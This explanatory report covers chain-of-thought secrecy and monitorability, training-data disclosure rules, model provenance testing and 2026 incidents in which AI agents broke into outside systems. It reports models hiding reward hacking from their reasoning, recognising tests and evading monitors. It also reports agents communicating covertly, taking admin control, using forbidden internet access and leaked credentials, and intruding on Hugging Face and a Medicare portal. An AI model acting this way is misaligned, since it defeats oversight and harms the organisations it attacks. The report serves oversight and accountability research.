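The other main argument for secrecy is that it helps prevent distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts to collect Claude's output, and gives this as the reason for encrypting Claude's reasoning. A model trained this way could gain Claude's abilities without the safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development. OpenAI also restricts how customers can reuse encrypted reasoning, partly to prevent distillation. Both companies also have an obvious commercial interest in preventing it. But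 distillation is a much stronger reason to withhold the reasoning from millions of customers, some of whom are rivals, than from a regulator or an evaluator under contract.

Reasoning can also contain material that nobody should publish. Anthropic notes that reasoning may include private information, which encryption protects if someone shares or leaks a transcript. Davies and Bearman add that models sometimes include dangerous information in their reasoning but leave it out of the final answer.

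### The case for showing it

Users who read the reasoning might catch mistakes before they cause harm. Dana could have stopped the agent if she had read that it was counting Sam as a team member. But she approved the changes after four seconds, so she probably wouldn't have read several pages of reasoning. Full reasoning is more useful to people with the time and skill to study it, such as a programmer working out why an agent keeps breaking the same file.

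A model's chain of thought can falsely reassure readers. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested how often a model's reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. Two models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch, and a faithful account would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In the rest, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer with no mention of the hint.

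Researchers trained models in six settings, each with a flaw the models could exploit to earn rewards. The models learned to exploit it more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings, their reasoning mentioned the flaw in fewer than 2% of cases.

This seems to contradict the 95% detection rate in Baker and colleagues' experiment, but the tasks were different. Cheating on a long coding task takes planning, and the model wrote its plans down, whereas choosing a hinted option takes none. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make a similar distinction in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). They argue that models reveal their reasoning partly because hard tasks require them to write down intermediate steps, and partly because they tend to write them down even when they don't need to. The first reason is more dependable,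 because a model that stops writing the steps down will fail at the task.

An investigator should treat a written plan to cheat in a model's chain of thought as strong evidence of misconduct, but the absence of one proves little, especially if the misconduct was easy enough to carry out without written reasoning.

Visibility also lets outsiders check what a developer claims about its model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to examine a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and could read its reasoning on two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of 10,000 runs, compared with 36% of 100 runs for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra looked far more honest from its actions alone, but according to OpenAI, it mentioned being tested in about half of the samples of its reasoning at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the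 low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, given this awareness and the short testing period. It could not make the same check on Sol because it had no access to Sol's reasoning.

Researchers who study open-weight models can publish all their data. *Lie to Me* (2026), which tests whether such models' reasoning is faithful, comes with its prompts, raw outputs and annotations, so anyone can recheck the results. Outsiders can't recheck results based on reasoning that only the developer can read.

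Showing readers a summary of the chain of thought is a compromise between publishing it in full and keeping it private. A developer can make the summary presentable without changing the original, and Anthropic never passes its summary back to the model that did the reasoning. But readers can't tell what the summary left out. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that the full reasoning of Claude models was about five times as long as the summary, and that one summary of a mathematical solution covered only how to format the answer.

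Even specialists can mistake a summary of a model's chain of thought for the original. In May 2026, *Beyond Training*, a catalogue of ways to govern AI systems in use, listed an option to see the full text for Anthropic's models, but Anthropic's current guide rules this out. Clearly labelling each summary and stating the length of the original would reduce the confusion.

### How much the reasoning reveals now

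OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra are the most detailed recent measurements. OpenAI gave a second model, the monitor, records of Astra's work and had it answer a question about each one, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer or whether Astra had cheated on a coding task. Depending on the test, the records included only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything. OpenAI then compared the monitor's answers with the correct ones.

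The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything catches every real case but clears no innocent ones, so it scores zero.

Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions. But Astra's reasoning was less informative than Sol's at most lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. In two tests, the gap remained even when both models wrote at length. Something in those tests had shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a separate, plausible justification, much as in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

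Astra's actions were easier to judge than Sol's, but this is less encouraging than it sounds. In one test, both models leaked confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid the leak less well. When the monitor could see everything, it generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

OpenAI also measured how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. The test suite has more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. Low scores are better for oversight, since a model that can't follow such an instruction probably can't disguise its reasoning either. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so OpenAI compared samples of similar length. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1%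 for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5.

This measures ability, and a model that can disguise its reasoning may never do so. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded, even against some of OpenAI's internal monitors. Monitors that could see its actions caught far more sabotage than those that saw only its reasoning, and a monitor that OpenAI built for the test and gave the full record missed almost nothing. This is a reason to keep the chain of thought and the action log together, so that an investigator can compare what the model wrote with what it did.

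OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task required inside unrelated text, so misconduct that takes careful planning should still leave traces in its chain of thought. But Astra can do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning, so fewer kinds of misconduct now require written planning. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, cited by OpenAI, suggest that the length of task Astra can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

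OpenAI released Astra anyway, because its other tests suggested the model was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. Apollo's caution about a model that often recognises tests weakens that reassurance. OpenAI expects that, if future models decline in the same way, it would soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

Other developers report smaller changes. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than its past models but found its reasoning still legible and informative, according to Davies and Bearman. The company found no increase in the model's control over its reasoning, after allowing for length. Anthropic reported a slight increase in control for Claude Mythos 5.1. The companies use different tests, so these results don't show whose models are easiest to oversee.

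### Giving some people full access

The reasons for keeping a model's chain of thought secret apply mainly to customers and rivals, while specialists are best able to use the full text. This suggests giving a small number of independent readers full access, users labelled summaries, and everyone else published measures of how informative the reasoning is.

Davies and Bearman recommend giving raw reasoning to qualified outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the developer. In a pilot assessment in early 2026, several developers shared raw reasoning from their internal models with METR under agreed terms. Google DeepMind has said it may grant such access if the access is proportionate to a specific purpose. These arrangements are voluntary, so the developer chooses who reads the reasoning and sets the timetable. Apollo had two days with Astra's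 reasoning and raised a serious doubt that it did not have time to resolve.

Another option is to release reasoning after an incident, when investigators have a specific question about what an agent was trying to do. METR's investigators examined agents' reasoning after the break-in at Hugging Face. The public usually gets only excerpts. In a report on another case of agent misbehaviour, OpenAI published extracts from the agents' reasoning beside "plain-language interpretations", presumably because the originals were hard to follow. Readers of such a report rely on the company to choose and interpret the extracts, so an independent investigator should be able to read the full text.

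Investigators also need the reasoning to still exist when they ask for it. A developer could include a hash of each chain of thought in its tamper-evident log to reveal any later edits.

Customers could also help preserve the chain of thought. With each response that includes reasoning, Anthropic returns an encrypted copy of the full text so that the model can continue from it later. OpenAI does the same for customers whose data it doesn't store. A customer who kept these copies could give them to an investigator after the developer's records had expired, and the developer could decrypt them voluntarily or under a court order. This would work only while the developer still had the key, but it would prevent the developer from quietly deleting the only copy.

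### Publishing measures of the reasoning

A developer can publish figures about its models' reasoning without releasing the reasoning itself. Davies and Bearman scored 21 possible disclosures for usefulness and practicality and selected five.

| Measure | What the developer would provide |
|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw reasoning for qualified outsiders, with enough detail about the model's design to judge whether it needs written reasoning for hard problems |
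| Naturalness | A score from 0 to 4 for how easily a person can follow the text |
| Faithfulness | Results from several tests of whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviours that the monitoring system misses |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with actions alone |

In Baker and colleagues' experiment, the uplift from reading the model's reasoning was 35 percentage points, from 60% to 95%. If uplift fell towards zero, because either the reasoning had become uninformative or monitors had become better at judging actions, preserving the text would matter less.

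Some of these measures are easy to apply. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) provides a prompt that lets an ordinary language model score reasoning for legibility and coverage. Coverage means whether the text includes the steps a person would need to reach the same answer. A high coverage score doesn't establish faithfulness, because the model may have reached its answer another way even if the written argument is complete and convincing.

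Davies and Bearman checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. They rated all three companies' disclosures full on uplift and partial on the other four measures. Most of the results come from the companies' own private tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat without the raw reasoning. Access is therefore the most important of the five measures, because it lets somebody check the other four.

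Publication may give developers a reason to keep their models' reasoning informative, particularly if their competitors must report too. The evidence for this effect is weak so far. OpenAI's figures for Astra drew criticism from the press and questions from a US senator, but the prospect of bad publicity had not stopped the company from releasing the model.

Developers could also train models to score well on a published test without making the models' reasoning more informative overall. To reduce this risk, Davies and Bearman mostly specify what developers should report and leave the choice of test to them. But a developer can then pick the test on which its model scores best, and companies remain hard to compare because their methods differ. A regulator could instead have an independent evaluator run the same undisclosed test on every company's models and replace it regularly, while the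 companies continue to publish results from their own tests.

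## What should be public about where a model came from?

An evaluator could read all of a model's reasoning and still not know whose books the model was trained on or which older model its developer started with. A model's origins raise three separate questions, and different people need the answers.

A novelist wants to know what data a model was trained on. A hospital buying a chatbot needs to know whether the chatbot was built from the same model as another in which researchers have just found a dangerous flaw. An investigator needs to know which version of a model gave a disputed answer. A label on an AI-generated picture provides none of this information, because it only identifies the picture as machine-made.

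### One book collection in four documents

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to describe their training data to three audiences. The public gets a summary that follows an official template, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls a "common minimal baseline". The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask for fuller technical documentation. Companies that build products on the model get a third document, and *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a guide to EU data protection and AI law, lists its minimum contents. California's AB 2013 has also required a public summary of training data since January 2026.

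Suppose a developer trains a model on 200,000 novels from a pirate website. The table shows how the novels might appear in each document.

| Document | Readers | What it would contain about the novels |
|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Everyone | The website's domain name or the name of the dataset, if it is large enough |
| EU technical documentation | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Where the novels came from, how the developer obtained, selected and filtered them, and how many there were |
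| EU information for downstream developers | Companies building on the model | The type and provenance of the data and how the developer cleaned it, perhaps "books from online sources, duplicates removed" |
| California summary | Everyone | The source or owner, an approximate number of items, when the developer collected them, and whether any are under copyright |

None of these rules requires a list of titles, so a novelist could read both public summaries and still not know whether her book was in the collection.

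How the novels appear in the EU's public summary also depends on how the developer got them. If the developer scraped the website, it must name the domain if the site is in the top 10% by volume of scraped content, and a site with 200,000 novels almost certainly would be. If the developer downloaded the same novels as a ready-made public dataset, it must name the dataset only if the dataset makes up more than 3% of all the public data it used in that medium. At half a megabyte each, the novels total 100 gigabytes. If the developer's public text datasets total 10 terabytes, the novels are 1% of that, so a general description is enough.

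The AI Office could find out much more, but it must keep trade secrets confidential, so it couldn't simply pass the details to the novelist. The EU exempts most free, open-source models from the two non-public documents but not from the public summary. For those models, the summary may be the only account of the training data that the law requires.

### What developers have published

The EU duty to publish a summary of training content has applied to new models since August 2025. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none, although many large developers had released updated models by then (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). The AI Office could not start enforcing the duty until 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries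 for models already on the market when the duty took effect.

The search found four summaries from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. Blankvoort and colleagues scored all five against 242 checks. The Swiss model family Apertus did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, while Phi-4's document got 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered the template's question about whether the model was trained on public data by saying that it follows the relevant laws on personal information. However, Microsoft had not labelled the document as the required summary, so it may not have been trying to comply.

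These scores measure whether a summary is clear and complete. The scorers had no access to the training data, so a well-written false summary could have scored highly. Bria, an image-model company, did well partly because it reported using only licensed data, and the template calls for little information about such data.

California's law has produced more documents but not much more detail. California Civil Code section 3111 lists twelve topics for disclosure, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic (computer-generated) data. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), lawmakers weakened the bill after objections about trade secrets and feasibility, changing "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary" and letting developers give the number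 of data points in general ranges.

Shen and colleagues looked at what three large developers posted when the law took effect. OpenAI's short document mentions publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google posted an equally short statement covering its generative AI services from Ads to YouTube, and acknowledged that the datasets may include copyrighted material. Anthropic provided the most detail and tried to address every topic. Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three documents is specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

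A vague summary is a sensible choice for a company that fears lawsuits. If the company names a pirate website, publishers can use that as evidence in a copyright case that might cost it billions. California's AB 2013 doesn't set its own penalty or assign an agency to enforce it. The most likely way to enforce it is through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. In the EU, fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a large company has much more reason to take the summary seriously there.

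xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the California law. It argues that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment and destroys trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes it. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continues, objecting to the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). An appeals court heard the dispute on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later, as reported by Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

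California replies that the law requires only high-level facts and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. xAI's posted summary supports the state, since it lists broad categories such as public internet data, which would hardly help a competitor. But a summary this general also gives consumers little information, which weakens California's argument that disclosure helps them compare products.

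### Finding a model's parents

A developer can derive a new model from an older one in two main ways. Fine-tuning trains the older model's weights further, while distillation trains a separate model on the older model's answers.

Under the EU template, a developer that modifies an existing model should identify that model, and a developer that uses synthetic data should name the general-purpose models that generated it. AB 2013 covers whether a developer used synthetic data, but none of its twelve topics expressly covers which model produced the data or which model the developer started from.

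Even when a developer names the model it modified, that model may have no public summary of its own. The summary for Bielik, a Polish model, describes it as a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model, but Blankvoort and colleagues found no summary from Mistral. The summary for Hugging Face's SmolLM gave no details of the earlier model its developers had modified. Both earlier models may be old enough that their developers have until 2027 to publish summaries, but for now readers can learn what the later developers added and little about the data used to train the earlier models.

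Outsiders can sometimes identify a model's parent themselves by comparing the two models' weights, if they can download both. The units in each layer of a neural network have no natural order, and random starting values determine which unit ends up doing what. The units of two separately trained models should therefore match no better in their original order than in a shuffled one. Fine-tuning usually keeps the parent's order.

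To check whether two models are related, a tester can measure how well they match, then shuffle one model's units 999 times and measure again each time. If the original order matches better than every shuffle, the models are probably related, because separately trained models would produce this result only once in 1,000 tests. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, used tests of this kind on all 210 pairs of 21 downloadable models and correctly identified every related pair. A developer could defeat the simple version by reordering the units, which doesn't change the model's answers, so the researchers also designed a test that withstands reordering.

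When the weights are secret, a tester checking whether one model was derived from another has to rely on the models' answers. The test gives both models the same prompts and checks whether they agree more often than unrelated models do. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, tried this on more than 600 fairly small models. About 90% to 95% of the pairs their test flagged were related, and it found 80% to 90% of the derived models.

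Those rates can mislead anyone who uses such a test to search for copying. Suppose, with invented figures, that a test catches 85% of derived models and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs. A regulator that screens 10,000 pairs, of which 50 are related, would get about 43 correct flags and 100 false ones. The test is much more useful when the regulator already has a reason to suspect a particular pair, such as a tip from an employee.

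Distillation is harder to prove. The new model can have its own weights, so comparing weights doesn't help. Its answers may resemble the older model's, but that could also be because both learned from the same websites, or because the web is full of the older model's answers. Shen and colleagues discuss watermarks, which are statistical patterns that a developer hides in its model's output and that may persist in any model trained on it. Researchers are still trying to make watermarks hard to remove.

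### The dispute over Chinese distillation

In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, issued a public advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distillation. The agencies said these companies had been extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale since late 2024, and described this as the core of how they develop AI.

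The advisory alleges that Moonshot took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models, and that Z.AI took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the advisory lists 18 US models that Moonshot allegedly distilled. The companies allegedly used fraudulent accounts and sent requests through resellers that removed identifying information. Some prompts asked a model to explain the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, to try to extract its hidden chain of thought. The agencies were more cautious about the state's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

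China's commerce ministry called U.S. accusations against Chinese AI firms groundless and described distillation as "a normal technical and commercial issue", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry had claimed in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*. The foreign ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance.

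The US agencies accept that companies commonly distil models in legitimate work, so their dispute with the ministry is about how these six companies used the technique. The agencies accuse the companies of using fake accounts and breaking terms of service, and the ministry's defence that distillation is standard doesn't address those charges.

Outsiders can't settle the matter because the best evidence is in private records on both sides. The American developers' logs can show that a group of accounts sent millions of similar requests, and perhaps who controlled the accounts, but not what anyone did with the answers. Only the Chinese companies' training records could show that directly, and none of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment. The advisory is detailed enough to make the accusation credible, but it comes from one side's government and describes evidence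 that the public can't examine.

Public disclosure could help more with ordinary distillation than with the kind described in the advisory. If every developer named the models that generated its synthetic data, as the EU template provides for, buyers could see how much developers rely on each other's models. But a company that got its data through fake accounts would have an obvious reason not to name the model.

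### Which version is running

A summary is useful only if readers know which model it describes. The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) has a field for the summary's version and for links to earlier versions. California requires developers to update their documentation before releasing each substantial modification to the public. But Google's and OpenAI's California summaries cover many systems at once, so a reader can't connect any dataset with a particular model.

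Developers also often disclose less about a new release than about the one before it. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked 41 releases with downloadable weights against 24 requirements from a broader transparency index, covering training data, computing power and related matters. Across 24 comparisons of consecutive releases in the same family, disclosure fell in eleven, rose in six and stayed level in seven.

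A model's total score can hide changes in what its developer disclosed. Meta's first Llama model came with a list of named data sources and the share of training data from each. The report for Llama 3.1 explained data processing well but had no equivalent list. OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, scored the same as OLMo 2, but its documents no longer met the requirement to disclose which other models it depended on. Islam and Zaman credited older documents only when a developer stated that they still applied, so a lower score may mean that the developer forgot to say so. Readers also can't assume that an older description still fits a newer model.

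A digital signature can identify the exact version of a model that people download. The developer computes a hash of each file and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. Anyone can then use the developer's public key to check that the files came from that developer and that nobody has changed them since. If a hospital downloads a copy of a well-known model that an attacker has altered, the check fails.

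The signature can also cover a statement of the model's parent models and training data. This ties those claims to one set of files but, as with a tamper-evident log, doesn't make them true. Shen and colleagues suggest research into stronger evidence, such as having the developer commit to a dataset before training and later prove that it used only that data. Such a proof could expose substitutions, but it would not show whether the developer had the right to use the data.

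Customers who use a model over the internet never receive its files, so they cannot check them. They depend on the provider to give each version a fixed name and announce changes. They could send the same prompts every week and look for shifts in the answers, but some variation is normal, and they could not tell from the answers what caused a shift.

The advisory on distillation would make this harder. It suggests that providers secretly and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, while telling legitimate researchers. The Next Web objects that any wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it. If one of those customers was a clinic, the model name in its records would no longer fully explain the answers it got. Providers that do this should at least log every altered answer, so an investigator can later find the people affected.

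### Who needs the information

Current summaries are least useful to rights-holders, who have the most to gain from publication. In a survey for the UK government, 22% of artists reported that developers had used their work for training, and 63% were unsure, according to *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026). Some can find out by prompting a model, which is how the claimant in a German case against OpenAI showed that the model had memorised song lyrics. But a model may have learned from a book without ever repeating it, and Shen and colleagues note that models can also produce, word for word, a passage that was not in their training data.

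An artist needs a way to submit a work and get a yes or no on whether it is in the dataset. Shen and colleagues call this membership access, and they found no law that requires it. It would let the novelist check for her book without the developer publishing its whole collection. It would need careful design, since a search for exact phrases would miss a paraphrase or a translation. Someone independent would also have to test the answers against the real dataset, because a developer could falsely answer "no".

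Buyers mostly need to know a model's parent models and versions, and enough about its data to judge whether it suits their purpose. Asking the seller doesn't always work. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) quotes a company that sells object-detection software to public bodies and assured them that its data had been "collected and trained legally and exceeding industry best-practice standards". That answer received the lowest of three scores because it identified no data. A public summary gives small buyers some of the information that large buyers could demand in a contract, and the buyers' own customers can read it too.

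Researchers need different amounts of access for different questions. Descriptions of the data are enough to study how developers filter it, but checking whether the data represents a population takes a large random sample or the full dataset. Researchers also need to know whether test questions were in the training data, since a model that has already seen the answers will look more capable than it is. None of the 41 releases, including the most open ones, met Islam and Zaman's requirement on this.

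The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief arguing that ordinary users also benefit, as consumers and as citizens. Few users are likely to read a training-data summary, for the reasons Ben-Shahar and Schneider give. Users benefit mainly when journalists, researchers or rights-holders read it and find something wrong.

Some information is better kept for regulators and approved researchers. Full datasets can contain personal information and illegal images, and publishing them would spread both. Contracts with data suppliers and the exact methods for filtering and mixing data are plausible trade secrets, because a rival could copy them directly. The names of major sources, parent models and models used for distillation are much less revealing. Meta's first Llama report named its data sources and also gave their proportions. A regulator could therefore require developers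 to publish those names while keeping the underlying records private, and check the names against the records when a rights-holder or an employee disputes them.

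## Who was told, and when, after AI agents entered outside systems in 2026?

An organisation whose computers an AI agent has entered may need to change its passwords that day, so even an accurate notice can be nearly useless if it comes late. Notice is usually less urgent for a novelist, who can wait a few weeks to learn whether a developer trained a model on her book.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both found that agents they were training or testing had got into other organisations' systems without permission. The table gives the main dates, with a dash where the date is unclear.

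| Case and date of the event | Detected | Affected party told | Government told | Made public | By whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic agent enters outside systems, January | August | By September | – | September | Anthropic |
| Anthropic agents enter three organisations' systems, the earliest in April | Late July | By September | – | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki, earlier in 2026 | – | – | – | Early September | Reuters, then OpenAI |
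| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare portal, 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September (the agency itself), 15 September (national cyber agency) | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | By 13 July (Hugging Face), 19–20 July (OpenAI) | 20 July | By 16 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |

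### The Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI had an experimental internal model researching how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of the state of Victoria. When the agent had trouble finding the figures, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It got behind the portal's public pages between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages.

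The portal held totals, such as spending on each type of drug. The government said the agent had not reached anyone's personal information.

OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it had searched the records of billions of past training and evaluation runs and found the evidence there. The company then waited another four weeks to tell the agencies. It has since said that it wanted to finish investigating and give them a detailed account, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that compiles press reports and OpenAI's own statements.

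OpenAI sent Services Australia a five-paragraph email at 2:42 a.m. Australian time on 10 September. It went to an inbox where the public can report security flaws. Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the email on the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier that month. Marles said Altman did not mention the incident.

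Officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that two days later, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke to Altman by phone and then announced the breach. Albanese called both the delay and the manner of the notice unacceptable.

About 98 days passed between the intrusion and the announcement. For most of the first 55, the evidence was in OpenAI's records and apparently nobody had looked at it. OpenAI took about 29 more days to write to the agency, and the public heard 14 days later. Faster handling in Canberra could have shortened the delay by a week or so, but a monitor that flagged the agent's actions in June could have shortened it by nearly two months.

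### What an earlier warning was worth

Services Australia was already securing its systems on 14 September, the first working day after it read the email. If OpenAI had written in mid-August, the agency would probably have fixed the flaw about four weeks earlier. Until the agency fixed it, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. An agency that is told within days can also check its own server records before they expire.

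OpenAI had delayed the email so that it could send a complete account, but the account was still incomplete and may also have been inaccurate. OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (passwords or access keys). But according to Bot Mutiny's summary, OpenAI's public post later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The two statements might refer to different kinds of credentials. If they don't, an agency deciding which passwords to change would have relied on a false statement for more than two weeks.

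OpenAI wrote to three other Australian agencies in September: Victoria's health department on the 10th, New South Wales's crime statistics bureau on the 18th, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on the 24th, the day Albanese spoke. OpenAI said the institute's case had not met its threshold for disclosure, because the statistics its agents retrieved seemed to be public. But the agents had also tried and failed to get past the institute's access controls. The institute would surely have wanted to know about this near miss, since a more capable agent might succeed next time. Bot Mutiny points out that OpenAI has not otherwise explained its thresholds.

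### What publicity added in Australia

OpenAI published its fullest account only after the prime minister had spoken. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September, it apologised, described the incidents, set out changes, and offered the affected agencies technical help and money for cyber defence. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company admitted it had botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

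Publicity put pressure on the government as well. Albanese announced an inquiry that would also examine why Australia's own security agencies had not noticed the intrusion. In November, after a senator's request, a minister released the emails that revealed the unread inbox and the nine days it took to tell the prime minister's office. In the emails, government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. A confidential report to a regulator would probably have kept those delays private too.

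Outsiders could also start checking the story. Journalists at The Record, a cybersecurity news site, studied archived copies of the portal and found that an upgrade in March 2025 had let guests query it without logging in. They suggested that the agent might have done little more than the website's code was set up to let guests do, and that the files it supposedly wrote might have been charts that the portal produces automatically. Their analysis may understate what happened, because it came before OpenAI said in its post that the model had run commands and retrieved credentials. The agent's action log would help settle the question, but neither OpenAI nor the government had released it when The Record published its report.

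### Two months of warnings before Hugging Face

The Hugging Face case looks much better in the table, because OpenAI told the company within a day or so of the alert that led it to the attack. But its staff had seen signs of trouble since May. OpenAI lists them in the technical report it published on 26 August:

- In mid-May, agents in separate training runs began leaving notes for one another in a shared software store. Nobody had intended them to communicate.
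- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using these notes and saw cases of internet access that the rules did not allow.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the people on call advised that they did not need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after another alert, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of the software store. They took it offline, and the next day they reported the security flaw to the company that makes the software.
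- On 7 July, the tests resumed. Agents reached the internet the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Its incident response leaders did not know about the agents' message board in early July, or did not grasp what it meant. People examined parts of the record several times, but no one with the authority to stop the tests put those parts together. This differs from the earlier worked example, where a log usually failed because nobody examined it.

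OpenAI also reports that the automated guardrails on its products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. The agents ran without these guardrails because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without restrictions.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shared them with the other agents. An alert that day would have let Hugging Face cancel all 14 before the break-in began on 11 July. The agents might have found another way in, but Hugging Face would have been looking for them.

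### How two companies matched their records

Hugging Face found the intruders itself and cut off their access on 13 July. It then used AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions, and worked out in hours which systems and credentials they had touched. That would usually take days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The commercial models it tried first refused to read the log because it was full of attack commands, so it used an open-weight Chinese model on its own computers.

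The company published this account on 16 July, three days after it cut the agents off. It told users to replace their access tokens and said it had reported the attack to law enforcement. It had a detailed log of what the agents did, but did not know which model they ran on or who was running it.

After reading about the attack, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, OpenAI received a separate alert that agents were interfering with its research computers. While investigating that alert, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Neither company's private records had been enough on their own to show the connection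 between the agents and the attack.

OpenAI might have made the connection without Hugging Face's post, since the credentials gave it a reason to call the company. The post made the connection more likely, because OpenAI's investigators already knew that AI agents had attacked Hugging Face in an unexplained incident. It also warned Hugging Face's users five days before OpenAI disclosed its part.

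OpenAI's first announcement left out a lot. AI executives demanded more detail, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The public learned about the agents' earlier activity only in August, from a conference talk and then the report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with OpenAI's failure to act on that activity as a warning. Hugging Face most urgently needed to know whose agents had broken in and which credentials they held. The August report was more useful to other developers, because it describes how an ordinary test became an attack and which alerts staff misread.

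### What METR saw, and what it could not establish

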